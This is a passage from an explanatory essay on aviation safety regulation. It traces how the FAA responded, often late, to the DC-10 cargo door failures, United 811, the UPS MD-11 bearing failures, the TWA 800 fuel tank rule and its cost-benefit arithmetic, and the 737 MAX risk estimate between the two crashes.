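The FAA had already prepared an emergency airworthiness directive on the door, and airlines would have had to obey it. McDonnell Douglas proposed issuing its own service bulletins instead, and the FAA agreed. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009) describes the agreement as a personal one between the FAA's administrator and the president of the company's Douglas division. They decided that a directive was unnecessary because their organisations worked so well together. The FAA's regional office, which had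 been preparing the directive, then stopped pursuing it.

McDonnell Douglas had a commercial reason to prefer bulletins to an emergency order. It was competing with Boeing and Lockheed to sell wide-body airliners in a market that many people thought too small for all three, and an order would have publicized a serious fault in its aircraft. The FAA has since called the arrangement unprecedented for such an urgent safety problem, but the company's motive does not prove that sales influenced the FAA's decision.

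The company published two more bulletins soon after the accident. On 19 June it advised airlines to fit a one-inch window for viewing a locking pin, with placards showing the correct position. The window fogged easily and was about 15 feet above the ground, and at night the handler needed a flashlight to see through it. On 3 July the company advised adding a support plate to stop anyone forcing the handle shut. It issued the window bulletin as an alert, meaning that flight safety was at stake, but not the support plate bulletin, even though the agent at Detroit had forced the handle shut.

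Dan Applegate, director of product engineering at the DC-10 subcontractor Convair, thought these measures were inadequate and wrote to his manager about two weeks after Flight 96. In the memorandum, he recalled that the door had blown off during a pressure test in July 1970 and that the floor's collapse would have disabled the tail controls. He called the bulletins "Bandaid fixes". He thought even a perfect door would not be enough, because a bomb or a collision could also open a hole in the hold and bring down the floor. Unless the design changed, he expected DC-10s to be lost during the type's service life of more than twenty years.

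Convair's senior managers decided not to raise the matter with McDonnell Douglas because they assumed the company already knew. The memorandum came to light in lawsuits after the Paris crash and became a standard case in engineering ethics. It is strong evidence of what an engineer close to the project could foresee, but weaker evidence against the FAA, since nothing suggests that the agency saw it. The NTSB's letter of 6 July is stronger evidence against the FAA because it identified the same faults in the door and floor, and Shaffer had answered it.

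### Turkish Airlines 981

On 3 March 1974 Turkish Airlines Flight 981 stopped at Orly in Paris on its way from Istanbul to London. A strike had disrupted British Airways, and 216 more passengers boarded there. About ten minutes after takeoff, at roughly 11,000 feet, the rear cargo door came off. The floor above it collapsed, and six passengers fell out in their seats. The elevator and stabiliser cables all broke, so the pilots could no longer control the aircraft's pitch. The aircraft hit the forest of Ermenonville 77 seconds after the door came off.

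The damage was worse than on Flight 96 largely because the Turkish aircraft had rows of occupied seats above the weakest part of the floor, where the American Airlines aircraft had a galley area. The extra weight helped bring down more of the floor and break more of the cables.

Searchers found the door in fields about eight miles from the crash site. Its actuator had extended 277.5 millimetres instead of the full 297, so the hooks had never gone over center. The support plate was missing. McDonnell Douglas had recorded fitting it before delivery, but workers had only begun the job by roughly shaping the end of the lock tube. The pins and the warning switch were also misadjusted, so the cockpit light went out before the door was locked.

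The man who closed the door at Orly said he noticed nothing unusual. According to Design News, he could read neither English nor French, so he could not read the placards, and nobody had taught him what the window was for. The FAA suspected that he had forced the handle, as the agent had at Detroit. But when the French commission of inquiry tested a door in the same condition, with a bent link and a badly adjusted tube, the vent closed without excessive force, so he may well have been telling the truth.

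The commission concluded that Flight 96 had already revealed all these risks, but "no efficacious corrective action had followed". It pointed out that the FAA had not issued an airworthiness directive, so the repairs were optional. It recommended that regulators issue directives whenever safety could be at serious risk, "whatever the financial repercussions".

### Would a directive have saved the aircraft?

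In partial defence of its decision, the FAA considers it unclear whether a directive would have prevented the crash, because the records wrongly showed that the support plate was in place. An airline whose records show that a job is finished has little reason to do it again. When the FAA finally made the bulletins compulsory, the NTSB (1974) expected them to "substantially reduce" the risk of door failures.

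But the directive of March 1974 went beyond fitting parts. It required functional checks of the doors and required a trained person to look at the locking pins before each flight. The FAA also began inspecting DC-10s to see whether airlines were complying. Similar orders in 1972 would have given several people a chance to catch the mistake on the Turkish aircraft. They might still have missed it, because NTSB staff who looked through the windows on modified DC-10s had trouble seeing the pins even with a flashlight.

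The NTSB's larger objection was that the bulletins did not do what it had asked. All three predated its letter of July 1972, in which it recommended a new lock despite knowing about the existing inspections and safety features. On 22 March 1974, it wrote to the FAA that the first directive still did not meet the full intent of A-72-97, because a handler could close the vent with the pins out.

McDonnell Douglas had already published a better design, the "closed loop" lock, in a service bulletin on 25 October 1973. It prevented the vent from closing unless the latches were engaged and locked. After the crash, the FAA gave airlines just over three months to install it. If the FAA had set the same deadline when the bulletin appeared, airlines would have had to finish by early February 1974, a month before Flight 981. A crew might have botched that installation too, but this is the clearest point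 at which a binding order could have changed the outcome.

Fixing the floor might have taken longer. In February 1973 the NTSB answered Shaffer's doubts about feasibility by suggesting that even partial venting could prevent a complete collapse. After the crash, the FAA took until 1975 to order stronger protection for floors. At that pace, work begun in July 1972 might not have reached the Turkish aircraft in time. Unlike a better lock, though, a sound floor would have protected the passengers whatever the factory or the baggage handler had done to the door.

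### What became compulsory, and when

The NTSB describes the directive of 6 March 1974 as the first mandatory action on the cargo door. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes* (1975) dates the telegram to airlines 7 March. On either date, the order came within four days of the crash, after the repairs had been voluntary for nearly 21 months.

| Change to the door | McDonnell Douglas advised it | FAA ordered it |
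|---|---|---|
| Heavier wiring for the latch motors | 30 May 1972 | 6 or 7 March 1974 |
| Viewing window and placards | 19 June 1972 | 6 or 7 March 1974 |
| Support plate against forcing | 3 July 1972 | 6 or 7 March 1974 |
| Closed-loop lock | 25 October 1973 | 22 March 1974, for completion by 1 July |

A second order on the doors, the FAA's directive 74-12-07 (1974), required airlines to modify the vent doors and replace the viewing windows by 1 December 1974. The 1975 floor directive covered the Boeing 747, the Lockheed L-1011 and the Airbus A300 as well as the DC-10, because a large hole in any of them could endanger the floor.

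In 1980 the FAA revised its certification standards for new designs. Designers now had to show that an aircraft could withstand the sudden opening of a hole of area

$$H_0 = P A_s$$

up to a maximum of 20 square feet, about the size of the DC-10's rear cargo door. Here $A_s$ is the cross-sectional area of the pressurised fuselage and $P$ is a factor that increases with that area. The new standards also required a way to see whether an outward-opening door was locked, a warning to the crew if it was not, and a means of preventing unsafe pressurisation.

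The lesson about floors later led the FAA to act without waiting for another crash. In 2003 it found that insulation on some Boeing 767s could block the flow of air out of the cabin after a sudden loss of pressure in the hold. It ordered airlines to install new insulation blankets, a change that affected about 739 aircraft worldwide. The FAA was slower to act on doors, and did not review the cargo doors of other airliners already in service until two more accidents in 1989.

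### United 811: a binding order with a late deadline

On 24 February 1989, United Airlines Flight 811, a Boeing 747, was climbing away from Honolulu when its forward cargo door opened at more than 22,000 feet. The door tore away a large piece of the cabin wall, and the escaping air swept nine passengers out over the sea. The pilots shut down the two damaged engines on the right wing and returned to Honolulu with everyone else.

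In March 1987 a Pan Am 747 returned to London because it could not hold pressure. Its forward cargo door was open by an inch and a half along the bottom, yet the handle was closed and the cockpit warning light was off. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-122*, the steel latches had bent aside the aluminium lock sectors that should have kept them from turning.

This time the FAA did issue a directive. In July 1988, sixteen months after the incident, it ordered airlines to reinforce the lock sectors with steel, but gave them time to schedule the work. United planned to modify the accident aircraft in April 1989, two months after the nine passengers died. The FAA shortened the deadline at the end of March 1989. The NTSB named the lack of timely action by Boeing and the FAA as a contributing cause.

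The order would probably have prevented the accident, even though investigators had misidentified the cause of the incident that prompted it. They believed that ground staff had turned the Pan Am latches by hand. After a search team raised the United door from the seabed in 1990, investigators concluded that a faulty switch or wiring had driven the latches open electrically. The FAA determined that the steel-reinforced sectors would resist the latches whether they were turned by hand or electrically, and the NTSB agreed after reviewing the directive.

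Three weeks after Flight 811, a DC-9 freighter crashed after its cargo door opened during takeoff from a Texas air base. The NTSB said one contributing cause was that the FAA had failed to require changes to the door warning system, even though doors were known to have opened in flight.

### UPS 2976: ten broken bearings before the crash

On 4 November 2025, UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11 freighter, lost its left engine while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed into an industrial area. The three pilots and twelve people on the ground died. The MD-11 is a successor to the DC-10 and has a similar engine mounting.

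Each wing engine on an MD-11 hangs from a pylon. At the rear of the pylon, two metal lugs hold a round steel bearing, and a bolt through the bearing fastens the lugs to the wing. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* reported that fatigue cracks had started at a groove inside the bearing's outer ring and that the ring had split in two. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) describes evidence from a May 2026 hearing that connected the broken ring to the loss of the engine. Damage to the ring could shift the load on the lugs and crack them too. Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, had calculated that if one lug failed the other would hold, but both broke on Flight 2976.

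Investigators found ten earlier failures of these bearings. In 2002, in the first failure Boeing knew of, the ring had broken in half and one lug had bent. In September 2007 a maintenance company found a broken ring and a cracked lug on an aircraft with only 6,058 flights. Boeing judged that this was not a safety issue because its analysis showed almost no growth in the crack, but it did redesign the bearing without the groove.

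Boeing told airlines about the problem in a 2008 service letter, which it revised in 2011. Such letters are generally informational and less urgent than the service bulletins on the DC-10 door. In the revised letter, Boeing reported four broken rings on three aircraft but left out the damage to the lugs. It wrote that a failed bearing would not endanger a flight, and recommended the new design only as a replacement for unusable bearings. Airlines could still fit the old design. Claims Journal's *NTSB Says UPS Didn’t Act After 2011 Boeing Letter on Defect* (2026) reported testimony from the NTSB's lead investigator that UPS had reviewed both letters and concluded it did not need to do anything more.

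Boeing had also added a closer inspection of the bearing to its maintenance manual. But UPS told the NTSB that Boeing never put this inspection into the FAA-approved schedule, which would have made it compulsory (Funk, 2026, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*). In 2014 Boeing asked to postpone a separate set of detailed structural checks, which included the lugs, from 19,900 flights to 29,260, and the FAA agreed. The aircraft that crashed had made 21,043 flights, so the original limit would have required the checks before the accident.

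In 1972 the NTSB told the FAA exactly how a DC-10 could lose its door and its controls. Before the Louisville crash, by contrast, Boeing and the FAA misunderstood what a broken bearing could do, as officials from both acknowledged at the hearing. It took deaths to correct this technical misunderstanding, as it had with the Comet. The bent lug of 2002 and the cracked lug of 2007 could have corrected it earlier, but the evidence was scattered. Of the ten failures, seven were reported to Boeing and four to the FAA, and only two were reported to both. Boeing no longer has its analysis of the 2002 case. An FAA adviser testified that the 2007 crack was never reported through Boeing's formal process for notifying the agency of safety problems, and that the verdict might have been different if it had been.

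Four days after the crash, the FAA grounded every MD-11 until its operator had inspected it. On 14 November it extended the order to the DC-10 and the related MD-10, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025). UPS found broken rings on three of its 26 remaining MD-11s and retired all 26. FedEx resumed flying the MD-11 in May 2026 but had to replace the bearings every 4,000 flights. Boeing has also changed how it handles safety reports from aircraft in service, according to Fox Business' *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections*. The NTSB had not named a probable cause when Funk wrote in July 2026, and its final report was due in late 2026 or early 2027.

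## The TWA 800 fuel tank explosion: why regulators wait for deaths

On 17 July 1996, two months after the ValuJet crash, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 800 exploded off Long Island on its way from New York to Paris. All 230 people aboard the Boeing 747 died. Within months the NTSB asked the FAA to do something about the explosive vapour in airliners' fuel tanks. The FAA took twelve years to order a remedy for aircraft already in service, and gave airlines until 2017 to finish the work. Much of the delay was technical, but federal agencies must also show that an expensive rule is worth its cost. The FAA's published calculations for this rule show unusually clearly why regulators wait for deaths.

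### A nearly empty tank

A 747 carries fuel in its wings and in a large centre tank between them. The flight to Paris did not need the centre tank, which can hold nearly 13,000 gallons but contained only about 50 gallons of leftover fuel. This made the tank more dangerous than if it had been full, because the vapour above the fuel is what explodes. The day was hot, and air conditioning units directly beneath the tank had been running for about two and a half hours.

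The FAA's *Boeing 747-100* describes a test flight that recreated these conditions for the NTSB. The vapour reached 145°F before the aircraft taxied out. At 13,700 feet, where TWA 800 exploded, it was still between 103 and 127°F. Vapour from ordinary jet fuel is too thin to burn below about 100°F at sea level, and this threshold falls with altitude.

The NTSB's report, *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean* (2000), was finished four years after the crash and did not establish what had ignited the vapour. The NTSB thought the most likely source was a short circuit outside the tank that sent high voltage along the fuel gauge's wires to a hidden fault inside. It also blamed Boeing's decision to put heat sources under the tank, and the belief among manufacturers and regulators that they could prevent explosions solely by keeping out anything that might ignite the vapour.

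Some witnesses reported a missile, so the FBI investigated alongside the NTSB. Searchers found no trace of a bomb or missile in the wreckage, and the FBI ruled out terrorism in November 1997, according to Plane & Pilot's *What Caused TWA Flight 800 To Explode Mid-Air?* The NTSB later judged it very unlikely that a missile fragment had ignited the tank.

### Relying on one defence

Regulators had always assumed that the vapour in a fuel tank might be flammable, so they concentrated on preventing sparks. Manufacturers showed that the fuel gauge's probes could take several thousand volts without sparking. They expected a worn part to stop working before it became dangerous, so airlines left the probes in place for the life of the aircraft without routine inspection.

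Two earlier explosions had already given reason to doubt this. In 1963 lightning blew up a fuel tank on a Pan American 707 near Elkton, Maryland, and the FAA responded with rules on lightning. In 1989 a bomb on an Avianca 727 over Bogotá punctured the centre tank and ignited the vapour. The NTSB concluded that the bomb alone would not have destroyed the aircraft.

The closest precursor came on 11 May 1990, when the centre tank of a Philippine Airlines 737 exploded at Manila as the aircraft was leaving the gate. Eight people died. As with TWA 800, the weather was warm and the tank was nearly empty, and investigators could not identify the ignition source. As a precaution, 737 operators no longer left fuel pumps running for long periods in empty centre tanks.

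The 230 deaths on TWA 800 prompted investigators to inspect dozens of other aircraft and go through thousands of maintenance records. They found wrongly assembled pumps, contaminated gauge probes and decaying wires on many models. Most of this knowledge came from aircraft that had not crashed, so investigators could have acquired it after the Manila explosion.

Inerting a fuel tank would prevent an explosion whatever the source of the spark. It means replacing some of the air above the fuel with nitrogen until there is too little oxygen for the vapour to burn. Military aircraft already used it, but in the late 1990s an advisory committee on aviation rules judged the military systems too heavy, complicated, unreliable and expensive for airliners.

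Part of the difficulty was the military standard, which required oxygen in a combat aircraft's fuel tanks to be below 9%, compared with about 21% in air, so that the aircraft could survive incendiary bullets. FAA tests later established that 12% was low enough for the hazards an airliner faces, which made a simpler and cheaper system possible.

### Two rules in twelve years

The NTSB made its first recommendations on flammable vapour in December 1996, according to Aero Corner's *TWA Flight 800*. The FAA dealt with ignition sources first, proposing a rule in October 1999 and issuing it in May 2001. That rule, *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review, Flammability Reduction* (2001), required manufacturers to show that nothing in their existing tanks could ignite the vapour, and to write inspection instructions for airlines. Only new designs had to limit the vapour or be able to withstand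 its ignition. Airlines had until December 2004 to adopt the inspections, but the FAA's *Fuel Tank Safety Compliance Extension (Final Rule) and Aging Airplane Program Update* (2004) gave them four more years.

The manufacturers' reviews found many ignition sources but missed others that were discovered later. The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) describes several. A badly fitted screw in an Airbus A320 fuel pump could drop into the electrical windings and make a spark. Someone left a cover off a Boeing 777 during maintenance, and the plane flew for more than 30 days with a hole between its centre tank and the wheel well, where the brakes can get hot enough to ignite fuel. A pump designed to the strictest of the 2001 requirements produced an ignition source during its certification test. The FAA concluded that it would probably never find every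 possible ignition source.

The FAA proposed a rule on flammable vapour in November 2005 and adopted it in July 2008. The rule limits how much of the time a high-risk tank may contain flammable vapour. Manufacturers could choose the method, and they chose inerting. They had two years to design the equipment, and airlines had nine years to fit it to about 2,700 existing passenger aircraft. An association of TWA 800 families protested that this was too slow. The FAA replied that rushing the design work could introduce new errors.

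Inerting was not ready for airliners in 1996, and the research that made it practical took several of the twelve years. The FAA lost more time by trying to eliminate sparks first, the strategy that had already failed. Its rulemaking was also slow. In 1998 a National Research Council committee reported in *Barriers* that the FAA often took five to ten years to revise a design standard, and that more than 300 rules and proposals were waiting for it to act. Airbus and several airline associations also called the vapour rule premature, and some disputed whether it was worth the money.

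### The cost-benefit test

American presidents have required some version of this test for decades. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, traces it to a 1978 order by Jimmy Carter against unnecessary regulatory burdens. In 1981, Ronald Reagan ordered that a rule's benefits exceed its costs. Bill Clinton's 1993 order, which applied to the fuel tank rule, requires only that the benefits "justify" the costs. The 1998 committee found that, even under this looser wording, the FAA rarely adopted an NTSB recommendation that failed a cost-benefit test.

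To compare lives with dollars, the government uses the value of a statistical life, the sum it counts as the benefit of preventing one expected death. The figure reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the Department of Transportation's current figure, in 2025 dollars, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, page last updated March 2026). The department started at $2.5 million in 1993, and the FAA used $5.5 million for the 2008 rule.

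The core of the calculation is a multiplication:

$$\text{benefit} = \text{accidents expected} \times \text{share prevented} \times \text{deaths per accident} \times \text{value of a statistical life}$$

The FAA expected the affected passenger aircraft to fly 364 million hours between 2008 and 2042. At one explosion per 100 million hours, that meant 3.64 explosions. It assumed that the 2001 rule on sparks would prevent half, leaving 1.82. The vapour rule would prevent 1.52 of those, or about 83.5%, since many aircraft would fly for years before they got the equipment. The FAA expected 142 deaths from an explosion in flight and 14 from one on the ground, and thought that four in five would happen in flight. That makes an average of 116.4 deaths. In millions of dollars:

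$$1.82 \times 0.835 \times 116.4 \times 5.5 \approx 973$$

The equipment and the extra fuel to carry it would cost $2,176 million over the same period. The FAA also counted the destroyed aircraft and the ticket sales that airlines lose after a crash, which raised the benefit to about $1.5 billion. It then discounted both benefits and costs by 7% a year, so preventing a death 14 years later counted about 39% as much as preventing one immediately. After discounting, the benefits were $657 million and the costs were $1,012 million.

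The FAA adopted the rule even though its estimated costs exceeded its estimated benefits by $355 million. The agency argued that averages are a poor guide to rare disasters, and that the rule would pay for itself if it prevented the loss of one airliner with 190 people aboard by 2012. The GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Aviation Administration* (2008), a review by Congress's auditors, records the FAA's estimate of a 23% chance that the measured benefits would exceed the costs. But the average already accounts for the chance of an early crash. In effect, the FAA was buying insurance by accepting a cost higher than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe.

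The result also depended heavily on a guess about what share of explosions the 2001 rule would prevent. The vapour rule's benefit rose to $989 million if that share was a quarter and fell to $330 million if it was three-quarters. The airlines' trade association wanted the FAA to assume 90% but supplied no data. Benefits exceeded costs in three of the 18 combinations of assumptions the FAA tried.

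Today's higher value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, might not have changed the result of the cost-benefit analysis. Consumer prices rose by a little over half between 2007 and 2025, so that amount is worth roughly $9 million in the 2007 dollars the FAA used. If the FAA's figures are extended to that value, the rule's benefits would still fall short of its costs at a 7% discount rate, but would narrowly exceed them at 3%.

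### The same sum without the crashes

The rate of one explosion per 100 million flight hours was based on three accidents: Manila, TWA 800 and a Thai Airways 737 that exploded on the ground at Bangkok in 2001, killing one person. The FAA had first proposed a rate of one per 60 million. Most of the airlines and trade groups that objected wanted one per 140 million, the result of dividing the three accidents by the 430 million hours such aircraft had flown through 2005. The FAA settled on Boeing's figure of 100 million because repairs made after TWA 800 had probably made later flights safer.

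The benefit is proportional to the accident rate, so removing past explosions from the record lowers both by the same proportion. The table keeps all the FAA's other assumptions.

| Past explosions in the record | Future explosions the rule would prevent | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the actual record) | 1.52 | $657 million | $1,012 million |
| 2 | 1.01 | $438 million | $1,012 million |
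| 1 | 0.51 | $219 million | $1,012 million |
| 0 | 0 | $0 | $1,012 million |

The tanks are equally dangerous in every row. Even before any explosion, a careful analyst would put the risk above zero. One common statistical convention is to count half an accident when none has occurred, which gives a benefit of about $110 million, only a ninth of the cost.

A clean record is also weak evidence of safety when accidents are this rare. If the true rate were one explosion per 140 million hours, the chance of flying the first 100 million hours without one would be about even, and the chance of flying all 430 million without one would be roughly one in twenty.

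In principle, engineers could estimate the danger without counting accidents, by working out how often sparks occur and how often the vapour would burn. The FAA considered this but had no validated data on how often ignition sources develop, and experts' estimates varied widely. It therefore had to rely on the small number of accidents.

The answer Mary Schiavo complained about, that there had never been a major crash, is a serious argument when a cost-benefit analysis relies on past accidents. Such an analysis also makes new rules harder to justify as flying becomes safer, because each year without a crash lowers their estimated benefit.

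### Rules that cannot pass

In *Harsh Truth*, William Voss (2012), who ran the international Flight Safety Foundation, defended telling a reporter that advancing safety through regulation "can't be done without further loss of life". No major US airline had crashed in over a decade. The FAA had barely managed to justify a rule on pilot fatigue, and Voss thought that even commonsense changes to outdated training could not be justified under the standard formula.

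The FAA worked around this by persuading airlines to adopt safety programmes voluntarily, an approach Voss called very successful. But an airline that pays for these programmes may have to compete with airlines that don't. Taken literally, Voss's claim about rules is too strong, since Congress can order a rule regardless of its cost-benefit analysis. The fuel tank rule was also adopted after failing that analysis, though this followed the TWA 800 explosion.

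The formula is harder to apply to flight recorders, because they produce information. In November 2005 a Cessna Caravan crashed near Moscow with ice on its wings, killing eight people. Unlike most Caravans, it carried recorders, which Russia required. According to The Air Current, the data confirmed that the published minimum speeds for flying in ice were too low, a fault that had contributed to several earlier crashes but that investigators had not fully understood.

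In 2013 the NTSB recommended recorders for all turbine-powered aircraft. The FAA agreed that the data would be useful but said it could not estimate how many lives the recorders would save. The cost was easy to state, at about $20,000 per aircraft, or $180 million in all. The NTSB conceded that the lack of a recorder never causes a crash. But without one, investigators may not discover the cause of a crash until more people have died from it. A cost-benefit test that gives no value to this knowledge makes it harder to learn from crashes.

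### The duty to promote aviation

A different explanation for the FAA's slowness is that it was too close to the airlines. For decades, the law required the agency to promote aviation as well as make it safe. In 1996, after the ValuJet and TWA crashes, Congress replaced "promote" with "encourage". But Congress also wrote that it did not mean to require any change in how the FAA worked, and that it wanted to address a public perception that the two duties conflicted.

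The amendment is therefore weak evidence of whether the old duty had done harm. It also didn't settle what the duty was. At an NTSB hearing in August 2024, an FAA employee who oversaw Boeing's factories agreed that the agency had a "dual mandate" and said it was hard to balance the two parts.

A week after the TWA 800 explosion, Donald Kettl, a scholar of public administration, acknowledged the conflict in *Perspective on Airline Safety* (1996) but thought two other pressures mattered far more. The industry was changing faster than the FAA could build the capacity to oversee it, and politicians wanted less regulation. Kettl put most of the blame on people who demanded "perfect safety at no cost".

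The fuel tank rules fit Kettl's account better than the charge that the FAA put promoting aviation ahead of safety. Congress changed the wording of the FAA's mandate within months of the crash, but the vapour rule still took until 2008. The FAA then imposed a billion-dollar cost over the objections of Airbus and much of the airline industry. The cost-benefit test also binds agencies that have no industry to promote, so it would have slowed an FAA devoted only to safety. This doesn't clear the agency in other cases, because a regulator that sympathises with airlines can use an unfavourable estimate as an excuse, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has.

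### Misspent money and haste

Defenders of the test argue that money spent on a negligible risk can't be spent on a larger one. In an extreme example from the fuel tank analysis, fitting the equipment to existing cargo aircraft would have cost about $31 billion for each death prevented. These aircraft carry few people and mostly fly at night, when it is cooler, and the FAA exempted them. Michael Huerta, who ran the FAA from 2013 to 2018, told The Air Current that if safety were a simple yes or no, "there would be no aviation industry".

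The 1998 committee made a related point in the National Academies' *Recommended Safety Management Process*. Faulty aircraft systems caused only a small share of accidents, and the committee wanted the FAA to set priorities by measured risk instead of by the latest crash. The weakness in this argument is that an airline spared the cost of a rule may use the savings to cut fares or pay shareholders instead of improving safety.

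Regulators can also act too quickly. The National Academies committee described how people first blamed terrorists for an in-flight explosion, and political pressure led the FAA to order aggressive new security measures. Airlines' costs rose and service got worse, with no measurable gain in safety. The committee did not name the flight, but the description fits TWA 800. Like the modifications to the Comet after the Elba crash, the measures addressed the wrong cause.

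Laws passed after a crash can also be poorly targeted. After a Colgan Air commuter flight crashed in 2009, Congress required most new airline co-pilots to have at least 1,500 hours of flying experience. This requirement was not among the 25 new recommendations the NTSB had made about the accident. The FAA found that it would add little safety at a high cost, but had no power to refuse it. People who want cockpit displays of nearby aircraft have also turned to Congress, after long delays before and after the 2025 Potomac collision.

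Even a fix for the right problem can go wrong. The FAA had ordered Teflon sleeves on the Boeing 727 to stop sparks from fuel pump wires. In May 2006 a wing tank exploded on a parked 727 in Bangalore, India, and early evidence suggested that the modification had made the sleeves wear out too soon.

These examples support finding the cause before choosing a remedy, but they do much less to justify waiting for people to die. Investigators could have inspected fuel tanks throughout the fleet after the Manila explosion without ordering any parts changed. Inerting did not depend on knowing the cause, because it protects a tank whatever makes the spark.

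## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 to 2019: a second crash before the first was acted on

The FAA took twelve years to order a remedy for the vapour in older airliners' fuel tanks, but it moved much faster after a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. It issued a binding order to pilots within nine days, and within five weeks its analysts had estimated how many more aircraft the fault might destroy. Boeing was still working on a repair when a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes were 132 days apart, compared with 21 months for the two DC-10 door failures.

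| Date | Event | Days after the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air Flight 610 crashes near Jakarta, killing 189 | 0 |
| 7 November 2018 | FAA issues an emergency airworthiness directive | 9 |
| 27 November 2018 | Boeing tells pilots to expect a fix in about six weeks | 29 |
| 3 December 2018 | FAA analysts estimate about 15 more crashes without a fix | 35 |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashes near Addis Ababa, killing 157 | 132 |
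| 11–12 March 2019 | China, then Europe, ground the MAX | 133–134 |
| 13 March 2019 | FAA grounds the MAX | 135 |
| July 2019 | FAA had expected the fix by now | about 260 |
| 18 November 2020 | FAA allows the MAX to fly again | 751 |
| December 2020 | Congress changes the certification law | about 790 |

### One faulty sensor

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading, so the software repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with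 the FAA's agreement.

### How the FAA estimated the risk

The emergency directive told pilots how to respond if the stabiliser moved on its own, but it did not mention MCAS. The FAA had already decided that the permanent fix was to redesign the software. It still had to judge whether the MAX could keep flying in the meantime.

For such decisions the FAA uses a method described in the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). Its basic formula is:

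$$\text{fleet risk} = \text{expected occurrences} \times P(\text{accident} \mid \text{occurrence}) \times \text{severity}$$

An occurrence here is a false sensor reading that sets off MCAS. For risk over a fleet's whole life, severity is measured as the share of people aboard who would die, so the result is roughly the number of fatal accidents expected. For risk before a repair is complete, severity is measured as the number of deaths.

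The FAA's analysts expected 15.4 fatal crashes and about 2,900 deaths without a fix. They assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), they expected the fleet to reach 4,800 aircraft and fly for about 30 years. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives 45 years.

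That was 770 times 0.02, the guideline above which the FAA considers corrective action for a passenger fleet. But exceeding the guideline did not require grounding the MAX. The FAA has a separate guideline of no more than three expected deaths during the repair period. It has no numerical threshold for grounding a fleet, which only the head of the agency can order.

### Why seven more months looked tolerable

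The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, seven months after the analysis. The House committee described the estimate as one crash every two years, or 0.3 crashes in seven months. But this spreads the crashes evenly over 30 years, even though most of the 4,800 aircraft had not yet been built. Boeing had delivered 387 by the second crash and was adding about 30 a month, so the fleet would have averaged roughly 380 aircraft over the seven months.

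If each aircraft flies for 30 years and is equally risky in every year, the expected number of crashes before the fix is:

$$\frac{15.4}{4{,}800 \times 30} \times 380 \times \frac{7}{12} \approx 0.024$$

That is about one chance in 42. Grounding several hundred new airliners to avoid that risk would have cost billions of dollars, while the directive seemed to offer protection at almost no cost.

The conversion implies four or five expected deaths, or about three if each aircraft flies for 45 years. The FAA's risk form, reproduced in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), appears to show about two, just under the guideline. The FAA concluded on the form that the risk was "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines received the new software. The estimates were so close to the guideline that modest changes in the assumptions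 could have reversed that conclusion.

The assumption about pilots mattered most, because the expected number of crashes rises in proportion to the share of crews who fail.

| Crews who fail to respond correctly | Crashes expected in seven months | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 0.024 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.24 | 21% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.2 | 69% |

The FAA already had some evidence against its assumption. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS misfired on the same aircraft and a different crew recovered, so one of the first two crews known to have faced the fault failed. If the true failure rate were one in 100, exactly one of two crews would fail about 2% of the time. Two flights are a tiny sample, and neither crew had seen the directive, but the FAA had no comparable record of crews succeeding after reading it.

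The rest of the forecast was more accurate. If only the pilots' response could keep a misfire from causing a crash, the FAA's figures imply about one misfire between the December analysis and 10 March. The only known misfire in that time was the fatal one on Ethiopian 302.

The method also did not show how uncertain the pilot assumption was. The National Academies found that the FAA's guidance compared a single best estimate with the threshold and gave no range of error. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian (*Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*) that the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

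### Relying on the pilots

Boeing had better evidence than the FAA about how quickly pilots would respond to a false MCAS activation. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser in four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record of telling the FAA.

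Four weeks after the Lion Air crash, Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union. They denied that a single fault could bring down the aircraft, because they counted a trained pilot as part of the system. They also argued that the procedure for a runaway stabiliser was the same whatever the cause. A union official replied that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

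Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later defended the decision to keep the MAX flying by arguing, as Boeing did, that pilots are expected to intervene when equipment fails. In February 2019 he told the two Democrats who led the House inquiry that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". He later said he had not known the details of the FAA's December estimate.

Steve Dickson, who took over the FAA after the crashes, told Congress in December 2019 that the agency had not known the root cause when it made the estimate. He later acknowledged in written answers that the FAA knew after the Lion Air crash that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. Investigators had not finished their work, but the FAA knew enough to require a redesign.

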